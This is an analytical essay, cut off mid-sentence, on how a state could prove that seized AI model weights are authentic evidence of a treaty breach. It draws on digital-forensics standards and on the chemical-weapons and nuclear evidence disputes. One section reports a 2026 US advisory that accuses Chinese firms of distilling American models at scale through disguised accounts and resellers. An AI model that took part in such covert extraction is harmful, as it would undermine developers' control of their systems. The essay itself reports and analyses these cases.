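# Chain of custody for seized or intercepted AI model weights

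## What a seized model file can show, and the forensic terms

A chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when and where they held it, and what they did to it. Police forces and courts keep such records for drugs, blood samples and hard drives. A government would need one for an AI model's files if it presented them as proof that another government had broken a commitment.

Suppose two states have agreed to limit the AI models that their companies may train. One of them, the capturing state, presents a set of model files and says that a company in the other state trained the model in breach of the agreement. The other, the accused state, would probably answer that the files are fakes or that somebody altered them.

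The capturing state must prove four things: the files came from the accused state's systems (origin), nobody has changed them since (integrity), they are the model that the developer trained or ran there (identity), and the model, or the way the developer made it, breaks a term of the agreement (breach). Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. For example, engineers often download other companies' published models for comparison, so a file may come from the accused developer's server and reach the laboratory unchanged, but still be another company's model.

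Chain of custody bears directly only on integrity. The record starts when the capturing state first obtains the files, and it can show that the laboratory's copy matches the one first obtained (the seized copy). It cannot show what happened earlier. If an intelligence officer planted a forged file on Monday and the log opened on Tuesday, even a flawless log would show only that the forgery had not changed since Tuesday. Establishing origin requires evidence about the place and moment of capture, and establishing identity requires something that links the file to the developer's own work.

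Breach depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids a capability, testers can run the model and look. A limit on the computation used in training is harder to check from a file. A common approximation for a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The files reveal N. They do not reveal D. A model with 100 billion weights takes about 6 × 10²³ operations to train on one trillion tokens and about 9 × 10²⁴ on fifteen trillion, and the two files would be the same size.

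### What the files contain

RAND, the American research institute, uses "weights" to mean all the learnable parameters a developer derives by training a model. They are stored as arrays of numbers in one or more large files. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes. Together with the model's code, the weights determine how the model behaves.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. It often includes the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights at each step. The widely used Adam optimizer, for example, keeps two extra running values for every weight. A finished model does not need these values to run, so finding them in a seized copy suggests that it came from a training run rather than from a server that only ran the model for users, though a capable forger could also produce them.

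The weights come with other files. A configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers. A tokenizer file determines how the software cuts text into numbered pieces, and with the wrong one the same weights produce nonsense. The other files include the code that loads and runs the model, and sometimes an instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Editing only these smaller files could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights, so a custody record has to cover every file. Training logs, settings and data would help most to establish identity and breach, but they are the least likely to be in the same folder.

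### The standard for handling digital evidence

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). This international standard is for the people who reach digital evidence first and the specialists and laboratory managers who work with them. It divides their work into four processes.

Identification means searching for, recognizing and documenting potential evidence. On a computing cluster, that would mean working out which of many thousands of files make up the model. Collection means gathering physical items, such as drives. Acquisition means making a copy of data "within a defined set". Preservation means safeguarding the evidence's integrity or original condition. An agent who takes a drive has collected evidence, while one who copies a folder over a network has acquired it. The drive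 may still hold deleted files and other traces of its history, but the copied folder holds only what the agent chose to copy. Imaging, as the standard defines it, preserves those traces by copying a storage medium bit for bit, including deleted data.

The standard also sets four requirements for handling evidence. Repeatability means getting the same test results in the same environment, with the same computer and drive. Reproducibility means getting them in a different environment, with another computer and operator. Auditability means that an independent assessor can check what the handlers did, and justifiability means that the handlers can defend the methods they chose. Auditability is the hardest to meet in a secret operation, because the agency that took the files would have to open its log to outsiders, some of whom the accused state would want to pick.

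Spoliation is making or allowing a change to potential evidence that lowers its evidential value, and tampering is deliberate spoliation. Because both terms include allowing a change, a custodian who carelessly lets a program rewrite files on a seized drive has committed spoliation, and one who knowingly leaves the drive where a colleague can alter it has tampered with it.

The ISO/IEC standard does not cover the analysis of evidence or prescribe particular tools, and it leaves admissibility, weight and relevance to each jurisdiction. It was written chiefly for legal and disciplinary proceedings, and the devices it lists range from hard drives and floppy disks to mobile phones, satellite navigation units and security cameras. It is meant to help evidence pass between jurisdictions, but it also requires users to adapt the procedures to the law that applies. Two rival states have no such law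 in common, and perhaps no court either. The standard also expects the first person on the scene to be "authorized, trained and qualified", and an accused state would be unlikely to concede that a foreign intelligence officer had authority to be there.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 27037 is still current. ISO confirmed it unchanged in 2018, according to the reference site ISO27001security, and ISO/IEC closed a further review on 3 December 2023. The American and British standards bodies, ANSI and BSI, sell the same text. ANSI lists a version reaffirmed in 2024 as the most recent, and BSI lists its version as current but under review. Companion standards cover some of what ISO/IEC 27037 omits. For example, ISO/IEC 27041 covers how to assure that investigators use suitable methods and tools properly. A capturing state that followed ISO/IEC 27037 could therefore claim recognised good practice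 in handling the files, but that alone would not show it had interpreted them correctly.

### Four ways to obtain the files

How the capturing state came by the files largely decides which of the four claims the accused state will attack.

In an agreed inspection, inspectors copy the files at the developer's premises under rules both sides accepted beforehand. Staff of the accused state can watch and keep a duplicate, which makes the files' origin hard to deny. The inspection is weakest at establishing identity, because the developer may have led the inspectors to a harmless model while the forbidden one ran elsewhere.

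Covert seizure, by burglary or hacking, gives the developer less chance to stage a display, because the agents choose what to take. But nobody from the other side witnesses the taking, so the custody record begins with only the capturing state's word. That state may also refuse to describe the operation, since a full account could expose an agent or a software flaw it still wants to use.

In an interception in transit, the capturing state copies the files as they cross a network or while a courier carries them on a drive. The copy may be incomplete or encrypted, and even a complete copy shows only that the files moved between two points. A model leaving a company's data centre might belong to a customer, and a model entering it might be a public download.

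Weights obtained through a leak or a defector come with a witness. An engineer who helped train the model can explain which run it came from, what it was for and who ordered it, which the files alone cannot establish. But the custody record before the handover is one person's account, and the accused state will say that the witness had a grudge, was paid, or copied the wrong folder.

Of these routes, only agreed inspection allows the accused state to take part in the record from the start. On the others, careful handling after capture cannot make up for the lack of a witness at the moment of capture. The capturing state has to look for other support, chiefly in material that the developer produced.

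### From AI failures to model evidence

The study of AI models as evidence is younger than the ISO standard. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) offered the first working definition of the field: the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They had accidents and attacks in mind, and wrote for police, insurers and courts. They therefore assessed the field by the tests American courts apply to expert evidence: whether the method has been tested, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant specialists accept it.

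Part of Baggili and Behzadan's scheme fits a dispute between states quite well, because it allows for the possibility that somebody manipulated or replaced a model on its way from maker to user. "Model authentication" means checking whether a model is the genuine one. "Model ballistics", named after the matching of a weapon to its type and owner, means identifying what kind of model it is and who created it. For authentication, they considered watermarks, hidden marks that a developer trains into a model, but warned that an adversary might tamper with or forge them. They thought hashing could be more reliable. A hash is a short value computed from a file, which in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. However, a hash can authenticate a file only by comparison with an earlier hash of the genuine one, and in a dispute between states the party most likely to hold that earlier hash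 is the accused developer.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (August 2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe later research as fragmented. It includes a study of the traces that one autonomous agent leaves, tools that rebuild the state of a failed model, and "fingerprints" that test whether one model derives from another. They try to unite the field by sorting cases by what an investigator can access. White-box access means holding the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. Grey-box access covers a deployed system's logs and settings but not the model's internals, and black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. A state that seized a model would probably have the weights but not the training data, which would put it between these categories. They expressly allow for such mixed cases.

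Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how fast each disappears. The contents of a processor's working memory come first, because the next request may overwrite them. Checkpoints and weights come eighth, and only the training data and the history of how the model was made are more stable. They class weights as static artifacts, which an investigator can hash and sign on acquisition, store in a form that can't be altered, and log at every transfer, much as with a conventional disk. The custody problems their paper leaves unsolved involve evidence that changes, such as an agent's memory, a document store that a model consults, or an online model that its provider updates without notice.

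Integrity is thus probably the easiest of the four claims to secure for weights. The other three gain less. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mainly have in mind a white-box investigator who owns the model and already knows where the files came from. Several of their tests also rely on things an owner has, such as a known good version for comparison, and they treat the results as indicators, not automatic proof of cause. Replaying a preserved model may not reproduce what it did before, because behaviour also depends on settings, random choices and the surrounding software. They find that ISO/IEC 27037 and related standards are a useful foundation but do not describe weights or checkpoints in detail. They present their own procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated across real investigations.

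### No public precedent, and the US advisory of September 2026

No government appears to have publicly presented a rival's captured weights as evidence, though one may have done so privately. Outsiders have little way to tell even whether a rival has obtained a model's weights. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, found no way to determine whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had stolen model weights. It judged theft unlikely because it found no secondary signs, and added that probably only the victim would notice such signs.

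The most detailed recent accusation by one AI power against another's companies concerned distillation, a different kind of copying in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In distillation, the imitator sends questions to the original model, gathers the answers and trains on them, and the original model's weights never leave their owner's servers.

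The agencies described the companies' conduct. They said that the six companies had drawn billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and they listed the models targeted and the skills copied. They said, for example, that Moonshot AI had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the technical details: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, resellers that disguised where requests came from, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. Anthropic had relied on similar evidence in an earlier accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax based on request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and checked the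 timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

Evidence of this kind comes from the accuser's side, since American companies would have generated and kept the logs. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI give the agencies' conclusions but reproduce no logs for others to examine. According to one entry, DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025. The evidence of a link to the Chinese state is weaker still. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld points out that they offered this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. These problems do not make the central charge weak. Helen Toner, a researcher on US-Chinese competition in AI and a former member of OpenAI's board, had already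 told a US Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation (Toner (2026)).

None of the six companies answered requests for comment (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded and a smear but did not address the allegations company by company (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry replied that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, and that distillation is a common practice that American firms also follow (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Most of that reply disputes breach by denying that the conduct was wrong. The advisory included no captured file whose origin or integrity China could contest. If it had included weights taken from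 a Chinese server, China could have contested them on those grounds, as Syria, Russia and Iran had already done with chemical samples and captured documents.

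## How Syria, Russia and Iran disputed earlier evidence

Most of what chemical weapons inspectors tested during Syria's civil war had been handled by other people first, as a seized model would have been. The inspectors worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. Syria's government and its ally Russia disputed their findings for years. Over roughly the same period, Iran argued with nuclear inspectors over documents that foreign intelligence services had obtained.

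### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

On 4 April 2017, reports spread of a chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria outside government control. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had a mandate to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. Its first inspectors left within 24 hours for a neighbouring country, where some of the casualties were in hospital. The mission judged the town too dangerous to visit, and no inspector reached it.

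The OPCW (2017) openly stated that, as a result, the inspectors could not study the ground, choose what to sample, take the samples or follow them from the source. Other people collected soil, plants and dead birds, and the inspectors received these between one week and two months after the attack. The inspectors asked for photographs, video and testimony to support each sample. The man who had collected the first batch belonged to Syrian Civil Defence, the volunteer rescuers known as the White Helmets. He attended the handover, explained every sample and gave an interview a few days later. From the handover on, the inspectors kept the samples in their possession or under seal and documented every transfer, but they acknowledged that they could not fully verify earlier custody.

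The mission therefore ranked its evidence partly by how many steps separated the source from the inspectors. Primary evidence consisted of first-hand testimony and specimens taken in the inspectors' presence and kept in their custody. Secondary evidence included samples that witnesses had collected and could support with testimony, documents or video. The lowest class consisted of samples without enough support, uncorroborated testimony, open-source material and information from governments. If a state captured a model file and handed it over with no witness to the capture and no record of it, the file would start in this class.

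### Specimens that inspectors saw taken, and specimens they received

The best evidence came from blood and tissue samples. On 5 April inspectors attended the autopsies of three people who had died after reaching the neighbouring country, and samples from all three indicated exposure to the nerve agent sarin or a very similar substance. On 8 April the inspectors watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients, and on 1 May they watched a nurse draw blood from an eleventh person. Eight of the eleven tested positive, and one of the three who tested negative appeared to have ordinary physical injuries.

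Medical staff inside Syria supplied specimens from another 14 people, and the inspectors had not seen any of these specimens being taken. Blood from 11 of the 14 tested positive. Blood from the other three tested negative, although other specimens from them contained a chemical that sarin leaves as it breaks down. The mission called those three results inconclusive and did not count them.

Two names appeared in both groups, so the mission ordered DNA tests to check specimens it had not controlled. In both cases, the blood from inside Syria and the blood drawn in front of the inspectors came from the same person, with less than about a one-in-a-billion probability of a chance match (identical twins aside). Both people had also tested positive in the witnessed samples. The mission then accepted the positive results for nine other people whose blood it had not seen drawn, also citing medical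 records and testimony.

That was a reasonable inference, but the DNA could show only whose blood was in the tube, not whether somebody had added something to it. Only the second, witnessed sample addressed that suspicion, and only for two people out of 14, whom the mission had picked because their names matched. Still, when evidence has a weak chain of custody, obtaining the same evidence again by a route the investigator controls is a good method. For a model, that might mean finding the same weights during a later inspection of the developer.

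### Two outside laboratories, and Syria's own

The OPCW Laboratory in the Netherlands split most of the environmental samples between two laboratories that the OPCW had designated to analyse authentic samples. A few samples were hard to divide and went to only one. The two laboratories agreed about the blood and tissue, but less closely about the environmental samples. Both found sarin in soil from the crater, but on a rock from the same place one found sarin and the other found only related chemicals. In soil from 50 metres away, the laboratory that had not found sarin on the rock detected a trace of it, and the other found none. Both found sarin's first breakdown product in all of these samples, so they disagreed about traces, not really about what had been there. Unlike portions of soil, copies of a model file would be identical, though laboratories could still get different results from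 running them.

Syria's government had its own samples, which it said an unnamed volunteer from Khan Shaykhun had supplied. Its Scientific Studies and Research Centre tested them. On 18 June, eleven weeks after the attack, inspectors collected portions of these samples at the centre and received a video of the original sampling. The OPCW Laboratory screened some of the portions before sending them on. Both sides reported results for five items. DIMP, in the table, is a by-product of making sarin, and hexamine is an industrial chemical.

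| Item | Syria's laboratory found | OPCW Laboratory found |
|---|---|---|
| Soil from the crater | Sarin, DIMP, hexamine | Sarin, DIMP, hexamine, two other by-products |
| Second soil sample from the crater | Sarin, DIMP, hexamine | Sarin, DIMP, three other by-products |
| Extract from two metal objects in the crater | DIMP, hexamine | Sarin, DIMP, hexamine, five other related chemicals |
| Soil 80 metres from the crater | DIMP, hexamine | DIMP |
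| Soil 75 metres north of the grain silos | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |

The mission judged these results broadly consistent with those on the White Helmets' samples. By the usual standards the Syrian samples had a poor history, because their collector was anonymous and a long time passed before any inspector saw them. But they did more than any others to settle what the substance was, because the accused government had tested them itself. In April, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, still called the use of chemical weapons unproven. By July, Shulgin (2017), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, accepted that someone had used sarin or a sarin-like substance, and cited the Syrian analyses as part of the confirmation. He considered it unresolved who had used it, how and in what circumstances.

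### Russia's objections in 2017

Russia first complained of double standards. Shulgin (2017), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shulgin*, told the OPCW's Executive Council in April that the Russian military had earlier sent the organisation samples from Syria, and that officials had questioned it at length about custody and produced no result in three months. He contrasted this with Turkish doctors, who had announced sarin within days. Whatever his motive, he asked fair questions: whether the OPCW had certified the doctors' laboratory, who had taken the samples, and whether they had followed the approved methods.

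He also objected that the mission worked in two teams, both under British leaders, and that one of them kept its membership secret. Russia and Iran proposed a new group of experts from Russia, China, the United States, Iran and other countries. The group would visit both Khan Shaykhun and al-Shayrat, the Syrian airbase that the United States had linked to the attack and struck with missiles on 7 April. The United States and its allies defeated the proposal in a vote.

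After the mission reported, Shulgin focused on its gaps. The inspectors had not visited the site, had no custody from the source, and did not know what kind of munition had released the agent. Somebody had since filled the crater with cement. The mission had also stated that it did no forensic analysis of the metadata in the witnesses' electronic files, so Shulgin argued that nobody could rule out foul play in the videos. This was probably his best point, because the inspectors had protected the files only from later changes, by locking memory cards before viewing them and working from copies. That could not show when or where somebody had made the videos. Hashing a seized model likewise cannot show when or where somebody made it.

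The mission had already given its reasons for not visiting the site. Nobody, including the Syrian government, disputed that there had been sarin or something like it, so a visit would have added little to the one fact the mission had to establish. A site also loses value as evidence while other people control it. Samples taken soon after the attack, with video and a witness, may be worth more than those an inspector takes weeks later. Shulgin exaggerated when he said that essentially none of the material was primary evidence, since inspectors had attended the autopsies and watched hospital staff draw blood. They could do this only because they went to the neighbouring country, a practice he called untenable.

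### Ltamenah and the copied recipe

The argument then moved to who was responsible. A joint OPCW and United Nations body had been determining this until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. According to al-bab (2020), a website on Arab politics, OPCW members voted in June 2018 to create a new team within their own organisation, where Russia had no veto. Russia tried to delay the start of the team's work and later opposed the OPCW's budget.

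The new Investigation and Identification Team's first report, issued in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. Syria denied the accusations. Russia's mission to the OPCW immediately complained about the handling of material evidence and about remote work with hostile sources, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*. Two months later, the mission circulated the Russian Federation's detailed paper *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use* (2020).

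The paper mainly objected to where the evidence was handed over. The White Helmets and others had given inspectors samples and metal fragments in a third country, months after the attacks. Some fragments from the attack of 24 March 2017 reached inspectors only on 19 February 2018. Russia said nothing proved who had collected them or how they had been stored in the meantime, and that they might have come from elsewhere in Syria or even another country. The team replied in its report that it had reconstructed and verified the steps by which inspectors secured custody. Russia dismissed this as an unproven inference. Its objection was reasonable for the months before the handover, because a reconstruction of that period depends on the word of those who held the items.

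Russia also counted more than 50 references to specialists and to specialised or forensic institutes whose nationality the team did not give. It objected to anonymous witnesses and to unidentified observers who had reportedly overheard pilots' radio traffic. It asked whether the OPCW had given Syria a portion of the samples. Russia said that, as far as it knew, Syria had asked many times and received nothing, and it called this a flagrant breach of the treaty. The treaty lets an inspected state keep part of any sample inspectors take on its territory, but outsiders had handed these samples over abroad.

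A portion would have been useful because several of Russia's technical objections were testable. Russia said that pure sarin decomposes within hours in warm weather, and asked how laboratories had found it on fragments that arrived almost a year later. It also argued that the fragments were too corroded to come from a recent bomb, and might be left over from old chemical bombs that Syria had converted to conventional use. The paper weakened this argument by conceding that the duration of the corrosion was hard to judge from photographs, then asserting that it clearly exceeded five years. Syrian specialists could have tested the argument with a fragment in their own laboratory.

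One objection, from Russia, concerned the sarin's composition more than its custody. The team had argued that the composition matched Syria's production method, which suggested that Syria was the source. Russia replied that the method had stopped being secret after 2013, when Syria described it to the OPCW and an American ship destroyed some of the ingredients, so anyone who knew the method could have reproduced the sarin to frame Syria. This reply does not show that anyone did, and making sarin takes more than knowing the method. But the possibility makes a chemical match weaker evidence when the suspected forger is a capable state. A capturing state that had a developer's weights would be even better able to forge a match, because it could start from the genuine weights.

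The OPCW has answered some of these complaints in general terms. Syria's government at the time was partly responsible for the lack of a visit and of Syrian participation, because it refused to let the team in and did not respond to its requests. The team withheld witnesses' identities to protect them. Russia had mocked the team's phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" as an admission of doubt, but the team called this the normal standard of proof for international fact-finding bodies.

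### The 2026 report and Russia's latest position

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened the country to the team. The team's fifth report, published in January 2026, covered Kafr Zeita, a town where 35 named people were injured on 1 October 2016 (OPCW, 2026). The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder there. Syrian officials supplied documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

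The team had clearly heard the earlier objections. It consulted nine outside experts from three regions, and says that none of its experts and specialists had worked on the incident before. It also tested whether the attack had been staged. In one scenario, someone released a chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack. In another, there was no chemical, only an empty commercial cylinder, false videos and people pretending to be ill. The OPCW had held the actual cylinder since April 2017. Specialists examined the corrosion inside it, looked for a marker of chlorine exposure in its paint and studied the loss of zinc from its brass valve. They also simulated more than 40,000 trajectories. These tests do not make up for the six months between the attack and the OPCW's receipt of the cylinder, but they make a planted cylinder less plausible, because its physical condition would also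 have to be consistent with staging. The team still did not visit Kafr Zeita, citing logistics, security and its judgment that little would remain after so long.

Russia's response in March 2026 was shorter than its paper on Ltamenah and mostly repeated earlier arguments. In *Выступление постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО В.Е.Тарабрина*, Tarabrin (2026), Russia's new ambassador to the OPCW, said that the underlying inquiry had violated chain of custody and had never visited the site. He added that the treaty gives nobody a mandate to assign responsibility, so the team should stop. He had also said this about the mandate the previous October, in TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons*. Anyone who accepts that claim would reject the team's findings however good the evidence was.

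Russia continued to dispute the evidence after Syria's government changed. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, Russia's UN ambassador said that good relations between the OPCW and the new Syrian authorities did not cancel old violations. He accused the OPCW of rewriting its report on a 2018 attack in Douma over the objections of its own inspectors, a charge the organisation rejects. He also argued that armed groups and air strikes had disturbed so many sites that no new sample could have a sound chain of custody. He said the OPCW should work with the material it already had, but Russia had spent years calling that material unreliable, so its positions would let it reject both old and new evidence.

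The political dispute has partly eased. In May 2026, Syria said it had detained 18 people on suspicion of involvement in Assad's chemical weapons programme (al-bab, *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts*, 2026). In July, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Russia welcomed the political agreement on closing the Syrian chemical file (Sputnik Arabic, *روسيا ترحب بتوافق منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية بشأن إغلاق الملف الكيميائي السوري*, 2026).

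Russia is still in dispute with the investigators. In April its Security Council said that the OPCW's secretariat had lost its independence and sided with the West (TASS, *Russian Security Council highlights political bias of OPCW technical mission in Syria*). In October Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN secretary-general to review the separate UN mechanism for investigating chemical and biological attacks (Sputnik, *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026).

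### Iran and the "alleged studies"

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was about computer files, which are closer to model weights than soil is. In 2005 the United States began showing the agency material that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The material described work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning a missile's re-entry vehicle, possibly to carry a nuclear warhead. The agency called these activities the "alleged studies".

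Iran said that the documents were forgeries and complained that it could not examine them properly. In a work plan of August 2007, it had promised to assess the documents once it received them. But the agency held much of the material only in electronic form, and the states that had supplied it did not let the agency give Iran copies of everything. Iran argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files, and pointed out that the papers had none of the secrecy markings one would expect on documents from a secret weapons programme. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, publicly urged the supplying states to share more, and told the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* in 2009 that there was still a major question about the documents' authenticity.

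By November 2011, under a new director general, the agency had judged the information credible overall, and it explained why in an annex to that month's report on Iran. The files ran to over a thousand pages of letters, reports, drawings and videos. They were technically complex and consistent with each other, and they included the routine working correspondence that a real programme produces. The agency had questioned the supplying state about its sources and forensic work. More than ten states had added other information, such as records of purchases, travel and payments. The agency also had its own interviews and satellite images, and material from Iran itself. All this material agreed reasonably well on the people, organisations, dates and technical content.

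A forger backed by an intelligence service would aim for this kind of consistency, and ten governments are not ten independent sources if some of them share intelligence. The material Iran itself provided is therefore the most interesting. The files contained a letter from an Iranian company with handwritten notes that connected it to the missile work. Iran showed the agency the original letter, which had no such notes. This tied the files to a real Iranian document but left open who had written the notes. A seized model could raise the same problem if authentic weights came with a doctored configuration file or training log.

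### The archive taken from Tehran

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open safes and took much of Iran's record of its earlier nuclear weapons work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that April that they had taken about 55,000 pages and about 55,000 more files on 183 compact discs. Photographing the papers would have been less conspicuous, but the Israelis reportedly took originals partly because Iran had dismissed the earlier files as forgeries. An examiner can study the ink, handwriting and stamps on original paper. Iran called this archive a fabrication too.

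A team from Harvard's Belfer Center, a research institute on international security, visited Israel in January 2019 and published *The Iran Nuclear Archive* that April. The team included former officials and nuclear specialists, who could judge whether the technical content made sense and compare it with what the IAEA had published years before. They found it convincing. But Israeli officials chose what the team saw and briefed them on it. The team did not examine the whole archive or run its own forensic tests, and it could not tell what Israel might have left out. Its opinion is useful expert evidence that the documents were plausible, but much weaker evidence about custody, for which the team depended on Israel.

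The IAEA took a more persuasive approach by using Israel's information as leads. In September 2018 Netanyahu named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a store of nuclear equipment. Inspectors took their own samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. After months of refusals, Iran let them into two more places in 2020, Varamin and Marivan, and samples from both also contained processed uranium. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Marivan and a third site had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

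This evidence did not depend on trusting the burglars, because the inspectors had chosen the sampling points and held the swabs from the start. Iran still objected, suggesting that a third party might have contaminated sites as sabotage. The agency saw no evidence of this. The objection shows that a determined state can allege tampering from before the samples were taken, even at sites it controlled.

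### The forged Niger documents

The IAEA has also identified forged documents by comparing them with genuine ones. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The agency obtained documents that seemed to record a sale by Niger, and its staff compared their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier.

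No custody record would have exposed the forgery, because the papers were fake before any official received them. The agency needed genuine documents from Niger, the supposed author, which had good reason to supply them. A developer accused of breaking the agreement would have a similar reason to open its records only if it had been framed. The forgery was also crude, so its exposure shows that comparison can catch careless forgers but is weaker evidence that it can catch careful ones.

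### The objections a rival can raise

These disputes produced twelve objections that an accused state could adapt to a seized model. Better handling of the evidence could have answered the first eight, at least in part, but not the last four.

1. Inspectors never visited the scene. Russia said this about Khan Shaykhun, Ltamenah and Kafr Zeita. Prompt access would have met the objection, though at Ltamenah Syria's own government withheld it.
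2. Nobody neutral saw where the items came from. A witness or a reliable recording at the moment of collection would have met this.
3. The accused state received no portion to test. Inspectors could have divided more of the samples. With a model this is much easier, because a copy takes nothing away from the original.
4. The accused state never saw the originals. Iran's complaint was procedural, and the states that supplied the files could have answered it by releasing them.
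5. Nobody checked the history of the electronic files. Shulgin was right that the Khan Shaykhun mission had not examined their metadata. It could have done so, although metadata can also be forged.
6. The accuser concealed its laboratories, experts and witnesses. Naming the laboratories would have been fairly cheap. Naming witnesses could have got them killed, and a capturing state would have the same trouble with its agents.
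7. Laboratories reported different results for the same sample. Agreed methods and detection limits, fixed before testing, would have removed much of the argument.
8. The investigators were partial, or held one side's evidence to a stricter standard. Common written rules and a jointly chosen team would have helped. They would not have satisfied a state determined to reject any team that found against it.
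9. Somebody copied the distinctive features. Russia said this of Syria's sarin recipe. Custody cannot exclude it, and only a feature that the supposed forger could not have known or reproduced would do so.
10. Somebody staged the scene or planted the material before the record began. Tests of the object can make this unlikely, as they did with the Kafr Zeita cylinder, but no later record can rule it out.
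11. The investigators had no right to assign blame. This is an argument about the treaty, and the parties can settle it only by agreeing on a mandate, preferably before there is anyone to accuse.
12. The accused state had no motive, and its enemies did. Russia argued that Syria was already winning around Ltamenah and gained nothing from sarin. A laboratory cannot test a motive, so other governments have to weigh this one for themselves.

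## Copying a model from storage, memory or network traffic

Russia and Iran often objected to gaps that nobody could fill afterwards, such as a missing witness or unexamined metadata. With a model, many such gaps arise while the capturing state copies it. The state may copy the model from the drives that store it, the memory of the machines that run it, or a network that carries it.

### Drives, images and file copies

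An investigator who finds a model on one ordinary computer can preserve the most by taking the drive, because later examiners can return to the original. If the drive has to stay, the investigator can make a forensic image, which is a bit-for-bit copy of the drive. Copying only the model files is quickest.

To make an image, the investigator connects the drive through a write blocker, a device or program that passes on commands to read the drive and blocks commands to change it. Without one, an ordinary operating system may start writing to the drive as soon as somebody connects it, for example by updating the times at which files were last opened, finishing an interrupted write or adding index files. A write blocker prevents these accidental changes but cannot stop a dishonest operator from leaving it out, so a recording of the procedure is worth having.

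Investigators usually have to copy a large model's files instead of imaging the drives that hold them. Developers save such a model as dozens or hundreds of separate files, partly so that many machines can write at once. The storage system splits these files into blocks and spreads them across many drives that also hold other projects' data, so a single drive would contain only fragments of the model. Imaging all the drives could mean copying petabytes (thousands of terabytes), and a write blocker does not help with drives that a live system is still using.

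Encryption is another reason to copy files. An encrypted drive is unreadable without its key, but a program with permission to use the live system can read the files in decrypted form. The investigator therefore requests the model's files from the storage system and accepts what it returns.

Copying only the model files loses a lot of evidence. The copy leaves out deleted files, including any earlier checkpoints that the developer had removed, and system logs, which might show who started the training run and which program wrote the weights. It can also lose the original file-system times, because an ordinary copy command stamps the new file with the time of copying, and options that keep the last-modified time may not keep the others. The forensic guide that Kent, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, covers four sources of data (files, operating systems,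 network traffic and applications), and a copy of the model files draws on only the first.

Investigators can recover some of this by saving a full listing of the surrounding folders, with each file's path, size, owner and timestamps. The listing would take up very little space even for a large project. It is weaker evidence than an image because a list is easy to fabricate, but it records the files investigators left behind as well as the ones they took.

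If training is still under way on a live system, the software may also replace a checkpoint while the investigator is copying it, and the copy will then mix files from two versions. Many storage systems can make a snapshot, a read-only view of the data at one instant, and the investigator should copy from that where possible.

### How long the copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

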